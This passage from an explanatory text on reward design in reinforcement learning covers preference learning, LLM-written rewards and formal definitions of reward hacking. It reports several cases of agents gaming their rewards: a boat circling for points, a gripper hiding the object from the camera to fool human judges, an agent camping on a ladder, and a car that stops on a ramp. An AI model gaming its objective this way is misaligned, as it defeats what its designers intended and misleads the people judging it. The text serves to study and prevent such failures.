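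These sums cover only the flights the designer has thought of. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that a reward learned from data can have a low error on that data and still lead to a policy that does far worse than the best one. This happens mainly because training moves the policy towards behaviour that is rare in the data. A hand-written reward that ranks three flights correctly may likewise rank a fourth wrongly. After the first training run, the designer can add the trained policy's flights to the list and rank them all again.

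### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

With dozens of flights, a designer needs a summary of how well the two rankings agree. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient provides one. A person looks at pairs of flights and says which flight in each pair is better. A program then computes the return of every flight and counts how often the flight with the higher return is the one the person chose:

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

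P is the number of pairs on which the returns and the person agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in their returns, and Y the number tied only in the person's judgement. Without ties, the score is (P − Q)/(P + Q). It ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Booth and colleagues used the same statistic to compare their rankings.

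The three flights above form three pairs. The first draft orders two of them correctly and one incorrectly, so it scores 1/3, with or without discounting. The second draft scores 1. The coefficient therefore gives the same score to a reward that ranks hovering above landing as to one that ranks crashing above hovering, although these faults would lead to very different behaviour.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the coefficient helps people design rewards. They asked 11 practitioners with a master's degree or doctorate to set the eight reward weights in the version of Lunar Lander with adjustable throttle. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, giving priority to landing on the pad. Participants saw 15 of these pairs. Whenever they changed a weight, they saw the new returns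 of both flights in every pair. Six participants also saw the coefficient, and a control group of five did not. Nobody trained an agent during the session.

Afterwards, Muslimani and colleagues used soft actor-critic to train agents on each participant's final reward, and ran 125 test flights per reward. A flight counted as a success if the craft touched down with at least one leg on the pad. Agents trained on rewards from participants who had seen the score succeeded in 63 per cent of flights on average, compared with 20 per cent for the control group (p = 0.042, one-sided test). Participants who had seen the score also reported about 30 per cent less mental workload, but they still needed 44 rounds of adjustment on average, compared with 50 in the control group.

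The averages hide a wide spread, and in the control group a single reward accounts for all the successes.

| Score of the final reward | Did the participant see the score? | Flights that landed on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | yes | 99% |
| 0.76 | yes | 100% |
| 0.75 | yes | 60% |
| 0.73 | yes | 17% |
| 0.68 | no | 0% |
| 0.64 | no | 99% |
| 0.62 | yes | 100% |
| 0.61 | no | 0% |
| 0.42 | yes | 0% |
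| 0.41 | no | 0% |
| 0.24 | no | 0% |

With so few participants, one or two different results could have changed the conclusion. The coefficient does seem useful for rejecting bad rewards, since none of the three rewards that scored below 0.5 led to a landing on the pad. But between 0.6 and 0.7, it doesn't separate rewards that work from rewards that fail.

Small differences between rewards can matter a lot, as with the two that scored 0.68 and 0.62. Both give 10 points for a safe landing and −10 for a crash, and most of their other weights are similar. But the higher-scoring reward also subtracts 0.1 points for every step on which the main engine fires, and the same for a side engine. After 200 steps of main engine use, this penalty cancels the 20-point difference between landing and crashing. That may be why its agents never landed on the pad, although its tilt penalty was also ten times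 as large as the other reward's. Calculating the returns for a slow landing and a quick crash would have revealed the problem.

The reward that scored 0.73 gives 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. Its returns mostly rank flights as the expert did. But the agent gets no guidance until it first lands, and it earns the same 1,000 points for landing away from the pad. Either problem could explain its low success rate. The coefficient measures only whether a reward ranks flights correctly, not how easily an agent can learn from it.

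The choice of pairs also affects the score. Some of the 148 pairs consist of two failures, and the expert preferred crashing quickly to hovering before an inevitable crash, because it saves fuel. A reward can therefore score higher if it ranks these failures in the same order as the expert.

### Searching for the weights automatically

A computer can also adjust the reward's weights. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) does this with a search that has two loops. The outer loop picks the reward weights and the settings of the learning method, and the inner loop trains a policy with them. The outer loop then scores the policy with a success measure that training never uses, and picks the next combination. To save time, the search trains most combinations only briefly and continues with the promising ones.

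In Lunar Lander, Dierkes and colleagues measured success by how long the craft took to land. The search could change the weights on distance, speed, tilt and leg contact, but not the fuel penalty or the final reward for landing or crashing. They ran each search five times and trained ten new agents with each winning combination. The table gives the median landing times; lower is better.

| What the search could change | PPO | Soft actor-critic |
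|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default values) | 273 | 208 |
| Reward weights only | 287 | 175 |
| Learning settings only | 265 | 194 |
| Both | 234 | 177 |

With soft actor-critic, searching over the reward weights alone did as well as searching over the weights and learning settings together. With PPO, the combined search looks clearly better in this table, but the results were close when Dierkes and colleagues also penalised policies whose landing times varied a lot. The search over reward weights alone then reached 223 and the combined search 227. They conclude that simpler tasks such as Lunar Lander generally gain nothing extra from the combined search. It helped more on harder tasks, such as teaching a simulated humanoid to walk. It also means the designer doesn't have to find good learning settings first.

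Reward weights and learning settings affect each other, even in Lunar Lander. Dierkes and colleagues studied several pairs of one weight and one learning setting. For each pair, they tried every combination of 100 weight values and 100 setting values, training ten PPO agents per combination. The best weight on distance depended strongly on the learning settings, but the best weight on tilt was mostly close to zero regardless of them. This fits the results of Booth and colleagues in Hungry-Thirsty.

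The best PPO combination has weights of about 3 for distance, 1 for speed, 0.2 for tilt and 4.5 for leg contact, compared with defaults of 100, 100, 100 and 10. With such small weights, the final bonus of 100 points dominates the return, and discounting favours the policy that collects it soonest.

With a smaller distance weight, the craft could have learned to land beside the pad, and measuring only landing time would not have revealed this. Dierkes and colleagues also scored their policies with the default reward, which gives distance its full weight. The best PPO policy scored 286 points, compared with 274 for policies trained with the default values, so it probably did not land faster by missing the pad.

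In another of their tasks, the second score revealed a fault in the default reward. A simulated robot arm has to wipe dirt off a table, and the success measure is the amount it removes. The combined search raised this amount from 101 to 136, close to the maximum of 142. Searching over the learning settings alone gave 132. Yet the default reward gave more points to the policies that wiped less, 134 against 127. It gives points for touching the table, so an arm that leaves some dirt and keeps its sponge on the table until time runs out can score higher than one that finishes quickly. The delivery drone that hovered near its platform exploited the same kind of reward.

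This kind of search takes a lot of computing. For Lunar Lander, each search with PPO used as many training steps as 133 full training runs and took about 4 hours. With soft actor-critic, each search used as many steps as 80 full runs and took about 60 hours.

### Rewards written by language models

A search over weights can only adjust existing reward terms, but a language model can write new ones, because a reward is a short piece of code. Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Eureka* (2023). They gave a language model the source code of a simulated task and a short description of the goal, and it wrote several candidate rewards. Their program trained a policy with each candidate and scored the resulting policy with a human-written success measure. The model then received statistics from the best run, including the value of each reward term at several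 points in training, and wrote new candidates. If a term hardly changes during training, it gives the agent little to learn from, so the model can rescale or replace it. After several rounds, the rewards did better than those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks.

This is the trial-and-error process from the start of this section, with a language model in place of the designer. It has the same weakness of favouring rewards that suit a particular training method and settings if every candidate uses the same ones. It also needs many training runs, which is why Muslimani and colleagues considered such tools too slow for a study with live participants.

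*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) applies the idea to the quadrotor that flies to changing goal points. The language model also derives the success measure from a written description of the craft and the task, so nobody has to supply it. The average candidate reward failed, so finding a good one took repeated runs. Deriving the measure automatically saves work but removes an independent check. If the model makes an error in interpreting the description, the same error can enter both the reward and the measure that should reveal it.

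Even when people write the success measure, the process optimises that measure and nothing else. The reward is only a means to a higher score, and a fault in the measure can pass into the reward. Chowdhury and Joshi's test for rocket landings, for example, had no limit on tilt. Suppose a language model writes two rewards for this rocket, with invented results:

| | Passes the test | Passes and lands upright |
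|---|---|---|
| Reward with a tilt penalty | 93% | 93% |
| Reward without a tilt penalty | 97% | 87% |

A program that compares only test scores picks the reward without the tilt penalty. The language model then receives statistics indicating that leaving out the penalty helped, so it is likely to leave it out of the next candidates too, and more rounds would reinforce the fault.

Once a search uses a success measure to choose between rewards, the measure becomes part of training, even if no agent receives it as a reward. The designer then needs a separate test that the search did not use, and new training runs with the selected reward to check that its score was not luck.

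## Learning the reward from demonstrations and comparisons

To specify a helicopter flip by hand, a designer has to give the helicopter's intended position, speed and attitude at every instant, and the resulting path has to be physically possible to fly. A skilled pilot can demonstrate the flip instead, and someone who can't fly one can often still tell which of two attempts is better. Demonstrations and comparisons can therefore replace much of the work of writing a reward, but a program then has to infer from them what the person wanted.

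### Learning aerobatics from a pilot

Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, had a pilot fly a radio-controlled helicopter to help them find a model of its motion and a reward. It became the first such helicopter to complete a flip, a roll and two kinds of funnel (fast circles with the tail or the nose towards the centre) without a pilot. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, describe a fuller version of the method:

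1. The pilot flies for 20 minutes, which gives enough data for a crude model of the helicopter's motion.
2. The pilot demonstrates the new manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers keep the best five or so.
3. A program infers the trajectory that the pilot was aiming for, and the researchers use the same flights to refine the model.
4. A reward penalises any departure from this trajectory, and a method from control theory computes the commands that maximise it.

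For the third step, the program treats each demonstration as a noisy copy of one hidden trajectory, flown at a slightly different pace. It alternates between matching the moments of each flight to the hidden trajectory and re-estimating that trajectory from the matched flights and the physics. The matching is needed because the helicopter might be upside down after 1 second in one flip and after 1.3 seconds in another. Averaging the flights at each instant would then mix different stages of the flip, and no helicopter could fly the result. The program also allows for slow drift and accepts advice from the pilot, such as that the helicopter should flip on the spot. Mistakes that differ from flight to flight mostly cancel out, but a mistake the pilot makes every time would remain in the estimated trajectory.

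The reward penalises squared errors in position, velocity, orientation and rotation, as well as abrupt changes in the controls. Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of such rewards worked well, probably because the helicopter could fly the inferred trajectory almost exactly. It often could not do so with trajectories specified by hand. Much of the difficulty of balancing reward terms may therefore come from asking for something the aircraft cannot do.

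The helicopters learned each new manoeuvre in less than an hour. They flew loops, continuous flips and rolls, stall turns, and landings by autorotation, in which air flowing through the rotor, rather than the engine, keeps it turning. They also flew "chaos", often considered the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, although the pilot had demonstrated only flips on the spot. According to the researchers, the helicopters flew as well as the pilot and often better, which is possible because the inferred trajectory can be cleaner than any single demonstration.

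### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

The helicopter method infers a trajectory, and the researchers then write a reward for following it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward itself, so that an agent can also act in situations the pilot never demonstrated. But a demonstration only shows what the pilot chose, and many rewards would lead to the same choice.

Suppose a pilot can land in two ways. A slow descent uses 40 units of fuel and touches down at 0.1 metres per second, while a fast one uses 30 units and touches down at 0.5. The pilot always chooses the slow descent. If the reward is −a × fuel − b × speed, this choice implies only that b is more than 25 times a, so b = 30a and b = 2,000a both fit. With a larger tank, the craft could also touch down at 0.05 metres per second by using 100 units of fuel. The original slow descent is still best if b = 30a, but the new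 one is better if b = 2,000a.

A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because no other flight scores higher. Adding a difference of potentials to a reward does not change which flight is best.

The pilot's reasons may be ambiguous too. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, in which case a helpful assistant should cook vegetables more often. Or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health, in which case the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

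### Learning from comparisons, step by step

Some behaviour is also too hard for a person to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. For these tasks, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare short video clips. Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent practises in the simulator. Its rewards come from a second neural network, the reward model.
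2. A person watches two clips of this practice, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call a tie or answer "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
3. The program adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the person's choices better.

To turn rewards into predictions, the program adds up the predicted rewards in each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

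P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

This is a logistic function of the difference between the totals. Suppose the reward model gives a total of 1.8 to a clip of a craft descending steadily and 0.6 to a clip of a craft wobbling. The difference is 1.2, so P = 1/(1 + e^−1.2) = 0.77.

Training reduces −log P for the clip the person chose. If the person picks the steady descent, this loss is 0.26. If the person picks the wobbling craft, which the model gave a probability of about 0.23, the loss is 1.46, and the gradient on the two totals is about 3.3 times as large and in the opposite direction. The model changes most when a choice contradicts its prediction.

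People sometimes click on the wrong clip even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10 per cent of choices are random, which changes the prediction above to 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.05 = 0.74. This assumption matters more when the totals are far apart. If they differ by 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower total, the loss is about 3 instead of 10, so a single mistake has less influence.

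Because only the difference in reward counts, adding the same number to the reward of every step doesn't change any prediction about clips of equal length. But in a landing task, that number acts as a survival bonus or a time penalty and can determine whether the craft lands or stays in the air, and the comparisons can't be used to choose it. Christiano and colleagues did not face this problem because they had removed early endings from their tasks. They did so for a different reason, to prevent the end of an episode from giving the agent information that did not come from the person.

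### The backflip

Christiano and colleagues first tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the hidden reward. In one task, with a four-legged robot, human choices worked considerably better than choices generated from the hidden reward, apparently because the researchers had told people to prefer a robot standing upright.

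They then taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat the flip. OpenAI's account of the project, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), adds that the agent had about 70 hours of simulated practice in that time. At 1.5 seconds per clip, the 900 pairs contain 45 minutes of video, or about 1 per cent of the practice, so the reward model had to score the rest.

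For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height and two other terms. The robot trained on it also flipped, but in their opinion "a lot less elegant[ly]". This test covered only two rewards for one manoeuvre, and the people who judged the clips had developed the method, so it does not establish how much time comparisons usually save.

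More recent work has changed how the reward model learns from the choices. Muslimani and colleagues turned their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the score for how well a reward ranks flights, into a training objective called Soft-TAC. For each pair, the program computes

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns under the learned reward, y is 1 if the person preferred the first flight and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the function responds to a difference. Training maximises the average over all pairs. Since tanh never leaves the range from −1 to 1, one wrong choice can do only limited damage, whereas the loss in the original formula keeps growing as the model becomes more confident.

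In Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, reward models trained with Soft-TAC did as well as or better than models trained with the usual loss. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the Soft-TAC models also captured different driving styles more distinctly. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit where α grows without bound, wrong choices do not change which reward is optimal if the choice for each pair is wrong less than half the time. At any α, the function is almost flat for large differences, so a model that is confidently wrong about a pair learns very little from a correct choice.

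### When the judge is mistaken

Neither Soft-TAC nor the 10 per cent allowance helps if people consistently prefer the wrong clip. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. It instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked much like grasping because the video had no depth. People preferred these clips, the reward model learned to give them a high reward, and training made the behaviour more likely.

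More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Similarly, a craft filmed from the side could land behind the pad but appear to be on it. In a simulator, a designer can check for this by reading the craft's position.

People may also see everything correctly but reward something other than the task. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on nine video games, using demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of clips per game. The researchers told the human judges to consider only the outcome visible in the clips. But in Pong and Breakout, the judges valued hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from missing the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In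 the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalize dying, and the agent became passive.

The judges also tended to prefer clips where the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. They presumably meant to encourage exploration, but the learned rewards left agents stuck repeating behaviour that achieved nothing.

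A reward model can also go wrong when the judge makes no mistakes, because it was trained on clips of only some behaviours. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing reward models from successful training runs and training new agents on them from scratch. In three games, including Montezuma's Revenge, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. They found no lasting exploits of this kind when the comparisons continued during training, because the judge then saw clips of an exploit and could mark them down. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar fault in Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start. Their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

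### The ladder and the confusion of means with ends

In Montezuma's Revenge, the character has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent, from experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, that climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, where a player could expect to earn points soon. The agent could collect this reward at every step but could complete the level only once.

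Marklund and colleagues explain this as a confusion of reward with value. The value V of a state measures how much reward the best policy can expect from there on, compared with its long-run average. A good state to pass through has a high value even if it earns nothing itself. They say that a learned reward conflates the two if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward and β, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation.

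Their example has three states, adapted here as the stages of a delivery. A drone waits at a depot, where a parcel has a 1 per cent chance of arriving at each step. It then hovers above the customer's pad, losing 1 point per step. When it lands, it receives 100 points and returns to the depot. The table gives each state's value relative to the depot, and the learned reward for β = 0.1.

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
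|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hovering above the pad | −1 | 97.1 | 8.8 |
| Landed with the parcel | 100 | 99.0 | 99.9 |

A full delivery takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them at the depot. It earns 99 points of true reward, or 0.97 a step. Under the learned reward it earns 108.7 points, or 1.07 a step, but hovering forever earns 8.8 a step. The drone therefore hovers and never delivers the parcel, and its true reward is −1 a step, the worst possible average. With these numbers, any β above about 0.02 causes this.

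The general theorem covers this three-state example with a delivery reward of M and a probability ε of leaving the depot at each step. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the policy that is best under the learned reward has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. This can happen because the drone cannot reach the most rewarding state often and can remain in a state with a high value but a low reward.

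A second result explains how comparisons could produce the confusion. Suppose people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state in which it ends, but the reward model is trained as if they considered only the rewards. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and their number is unlimited, then the learned reward equals V plus a constant. With that reward, the drone in the example hovers forever whenever M is above about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. Under the theorem about potentials, a designer can reward an increase in V but not V itself, so the agent has the same problem as the earlier delivery drone that got points for being near its platform.

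These results concern only the average reward over an endless task, without discounting. In the example with β = 0.1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a drone already above the pad still earns a higher learned return by hovering (881) than by delivering (210). At γ = 0.9, delivering earns more, 106 compared with 88. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem about slight conflation covers only this example, and that real learned rewards are unlikely to match their formula exactly.

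It is also unclear whether people's expectations caused the agent to stay on the ladder. In most of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that selected whichever clip had the higher game score, without anticipating later points. Each clip lasts 25 steps, and a choice between two clips does not show which step earned the points, so the reward model may give some of the credit to the steps just before. They note that agents can exploit this imprecise timing. It could also make the top of a ladder rewarding. The drone example works the same way whatever the source of the confusion.

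The remedy depends on the source, however. If the judge prefers clips that end in promising states, the second theorem implies that even unlimited similar comparisons would not correct the reward. The theorem assumes that the judge never starts to rate those clips lower, but a person who watched the agent stand on the ladder for a while might.

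## Finding out whether the agent exploits the reward or the simulator

Reward hacking can come from a fault in the reward or in the simulator. If the reward is at fault, the behaviour is physically possible and would earn just as much on a real craft scored with the same formula. A simulator exploit works only because the program computes the motion wrongly or leaves something out. The designer has to find out which fault it is, since a better reward formula doesn't correct the simulator's physics.

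### High scores from a faulty reward

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress. OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that a high score would mean good racing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and kept knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

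The simulated water and steering worked properly, and the game counted the targets correctly. The agent scored higher than people, but a record of how often the boat finished the race would have revealed the fault at once. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets as a badly designed shaping reward. The boat could return to where it had been without losing the points it had collected, like the bicycle that circled its starting point.

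Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. If the blocks are the same size, flipping the red block raises its bottom face to the same height as stacking it would, so both earn the same reward. A success measure that checked only this height would have counted the flipped block as a success. It would also have to check that the red block is the right way up and lies over the blue one. The rocket landing test that set no limit on tilt had the same kind of gap.

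The trainers of the simulated walker that moved on its hips had removed a height cutoff, which ended the episode when the robot's body dropped too low. A reward for moving forward does not require walking, so the cutoff had been part of how the trainers specified walking.

### High scores from a faulty simulator

In 1997, the software engineer Robert Feldt was developing a control program for an arresting system, which brakes a landing aircraft with a cable. He evolved his programs rather than training them with reinforcement learning. A computer scored many variants in a simulator and derived new ones from the best. A good program had to stop the aircraft without putting too much force on it. Some evolved programs braked with enormous force yet received perfect scores, because the force was too large a number for the simulator to store and overflowed to zero.

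A 16-bit counter holds whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. Adding 1 to 65,535 returns it to 0, just as a car's mileage counter starts again from zero after its highest number. If a simulator stores braking force in such a counter and the score favors lower force, a controller that brakes with a force of 65,536 units would score better than one that brakes gently with 500, because the simulator would record the larger force as 0.

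Feldt's scoring rule was reasonable, since a pilot needs low force, but the simulator gave it a wrong force value. A separate success measure based on the same value would not have helped, because a force of zero passes any limit on force.

Another example comes from a hide-and-seek experiment that OpenAI published in 2019, in which simulated hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes. The seekers eventually learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter, which became known as box surfing. The simulator let an agent move itself by applying a force to its own body, even when it was standing on a box, and if the agent held on to the box, the box moved with it. A success measure based on the result of the game would have counted this as a success, because the seekers did find the hiders, even though the way they reached them was physically impossible.

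Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but exploited a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. They argue that such cases matter for real machines, even though the real world has no simulator bugs, because the bug is one example of a wrong assumption and designers' assumptions about the real world can be wrong too. For instance, a system that directs real traffic might exploit a software fault in the routing infrastructure that its designers never considered. Their argument holds in principle, but it does not show that any particular simulator exploit has a real counterpart.

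The following table shows how the two faults usually differ.

| What the designer checks | Fault in the reward | Fault in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The success measure | Usually fails | May pass, because it relies on the same simulated numbers |
| Videos of episodes | Possible but unwanted behaviour | Often movements that no real craft could make |
| The same policy in a different simulator | Usually keeps its high reward | Usually loses it |

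Sometimes both the reward and the simulator are at fault. For example, Neuroflight's reward could not penalise the electric current that overheated the motors, because the simulator did not calculate it.

### Why collections of cases give no rates

Researchers have collected many cases like these. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 anecdotes from people who work with evolving programs. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by 2020. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 anecdotes from machine learning more widely, including 16 previously undocumented first-hand accounts from the researchers involved.

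A well-documented case proves that a kind of exploit can happen. The cases come from both evolution and reinforcement learning, so the problem does not depend on one learning method. They are also a useful list of exploits to test for. Dharna and colleagues group the failures they describe much as the two sections above do. In some, the agent games the training signal, and in others it breaks constraints that the developers thought the environment imposed.

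The collections cannot show how often exploitation happens, because nobody counted the training runs in which it did not. Sixty examples might come from a thousand runs or from ten million. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose their "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, so the proportion they accepted reflects only how good the stories were. This selection favours dramatic cases, but Lehman and colleagues also note that researchers usually treat such surprises as a nuisance, fix the bug and publish nothing, so many ordinary cases must be missing. These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows their size.

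Even with a complete record, deciding what to count would be a problem. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped block at one end and a brilliant, unconventional move by the Go program AlphaGo at the other. They say there is no objective way to separate the two kinds. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. Their cases support this in the sense that such behaviour turns up in many fields, but they don't show that it occurs in a large share of training runs.

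### When a higher proxy return can mean a worse policy

In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of the problem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a proxy reward with a true reward, which stands for what the designer really wants. Let J be the average return of a policy. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

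J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give the same return to two policies that differ in true return.

This example uses invented returns for three landing-craft policies under two proxy rewards. One proxy gives a point for any intact landing, and the other gives a higher reward for an earlier touchdown.

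| Policy | True return | Proxy for intact landing | Proxy for early touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lands beside the pad | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Lands on the pad | 100 | 1 | 0.8 |

The proxy for early touchdown is hackable because it ranks a landing beside the pad above a landing on it. The proxy for intact landing is unhackable for these three policies because it scores the two landings equally and never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

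This safety disappears if the agent can also follow a mixture of policies. Suppose a fourth policy lands on the pad in 80 per cent of episodes and crashes in the rest. Its true return is 80 and its proxy return is 0.8. It has a higher true return but a lower proxy return than the policy that always lands beside the pad, so the proxy for intact landing is now hackable too.

Skalse and colleagues show that almost any proxy ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. The argument is short for policies that can choose a behaviour at random at the start of an episode and then stick to it. Suppose one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. For any third policy, some mixture of these two has the same true return, and some mixture has the same proxy return. The craft that lands beside the pad has the same true return as a mixture with 60 per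 cent good landings, but the same proxy return as one with 100 per cent. Any mixture between the two, such as one with 80 per cent, therefore has a higher true return than that craft but a lower proxy return. Such reversals are impossible only if the two proportions are equal for every policy, in which case the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

The result also covers policies that choose actions at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state, although the proof is harder. If all such policies are possible, a proxy is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases, when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Adding a proper difference of potentials to the true reward is therefore safe, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but omitting a relevant detail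 is not. Restricting the comparison to policies that score well on the proxy doesn't make the omission safe either.

The theorem assumes a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. It doesn't cover a simulator with continuous positions and speeds, although the mixing argument does not seem to depend on the number of states.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a nontrivial unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies. In their example, a robot either cleans or skips each of three rooms. If the owner values all rooms equally, a reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Equal rewards for all three rooms are unhackable if the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable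 if the values are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the third room is then worth more than the other two together. The details that a designer leaves out must together matter less than any single thing the reward includes.

The same problem affects pass-or-fail limits. Skalse and colleagues compare a bell-shaped true reward with a proxy that gives a fixed reward within a certain range. For example, the true reward for hovering d metres from a target might be e^(−d²), while the proxy reward is 1 within 1.5 metres and 0 beyond that. A drone that always hovers 1 metre away gets a true reward of 0.37 and a proxy reward of 1. A drone that hovers exactly at the target in half of its flights and 2 metres away in the other half gets a higher average true reward, 0.51, but a lower average proxy reward, 0.5.

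This theorem proves that a bad pair of policies exists, but it doesn't show that training will move from the better one to the worse, or how much worse the second one is. If landing beside the pad had a true return of 99.9 instead of 60, the proxy for intact landing would still be hackable, but no reversal among mixtures of the three policies could lower the true return by more than 0.1 points. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and suggest studying proxies that are safe only approximately, or only under limited optimisation. Their result rules out a guarantee that covers every policy, so designers have to test the policies that training produces.

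### Experiments that record both rewards

In a controlled experiment, unlike a collection of anecdotes, researchers choose the proxy in advance and record the true reward in every run. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and an Atari video game. They built three kinds of faulty proxy: some put the wrong weight on a relevant term, some measured the right idea by the wrong quantity, and some measured it over too small a part of the world. Skalse and colleagues report that optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Pan and colleagues designed these proxies to be wrong, so this result doesn't estimate how often ordinary rewards fail.

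Pan and colleagues also varied the agents' capability, for example by changing the size of the network or the length of training. More capable agents often got a higher proxy return and a lower true return. In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward depends on the average journey time and the proxy on the average speed. Agents with small networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, because merging slows down the cars already on the highway.

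In an invented example, 19 cars travel at 30 metres per second and one stands still on the ramp, so the average speed of all 20 is 28.5. If the stopped car merges and all 20 then travel at 27, the average is 27. The proxy reward is therefore higher if the car stays on the ramp and never finishes its journey.

The change between the two behaviours was sudden. Skalse and colleagues describe similar plots from Pan and colleagues and from the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, in which both rewards rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy continues to rise. A designer who checks a small network or an early policy may therefore see no sign of the fault. Better optimisation can also bring out new behaviour in other ways. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, that learned to do cartwheels and exceeded earlier results by so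 much that it broke the simulator.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) shows the mechanism in a much smaller and simpler experiment, a world of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and one disposal bin. The agent can move, vacuum up dirt, empty its load into the bin, or cover dirt with a rug, and it can carry only one load at a time. The true reward counts the loads that reach the bin. The proxy reward, which represents a cheap sensor, counts the cells that do not look dirty, whether they are clean or covered. At the start, 20 cells count, and the maximum is 24 because the bin never counts.

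Osei first tested two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One policy covered all the dirt, and the other took it to the bin. She then trained a deep Q-network on a single layout for 500 episodes of 40 steps, using only the proxy reward and a potential-based shaping reward.

| Policy | Final proxy reward | Loads delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, covers dirt | 24.0 | 0 |
| Hand-written, delivers dirt | 23.9 | 3.6 |
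| Trained on the proxy | 23 | 0 |

The two hand-written policies earn almost the same proxy reward, so the score alone cannot distinguish them. By contrast, the exploit in CoastRunners produced a suspiciously high score.

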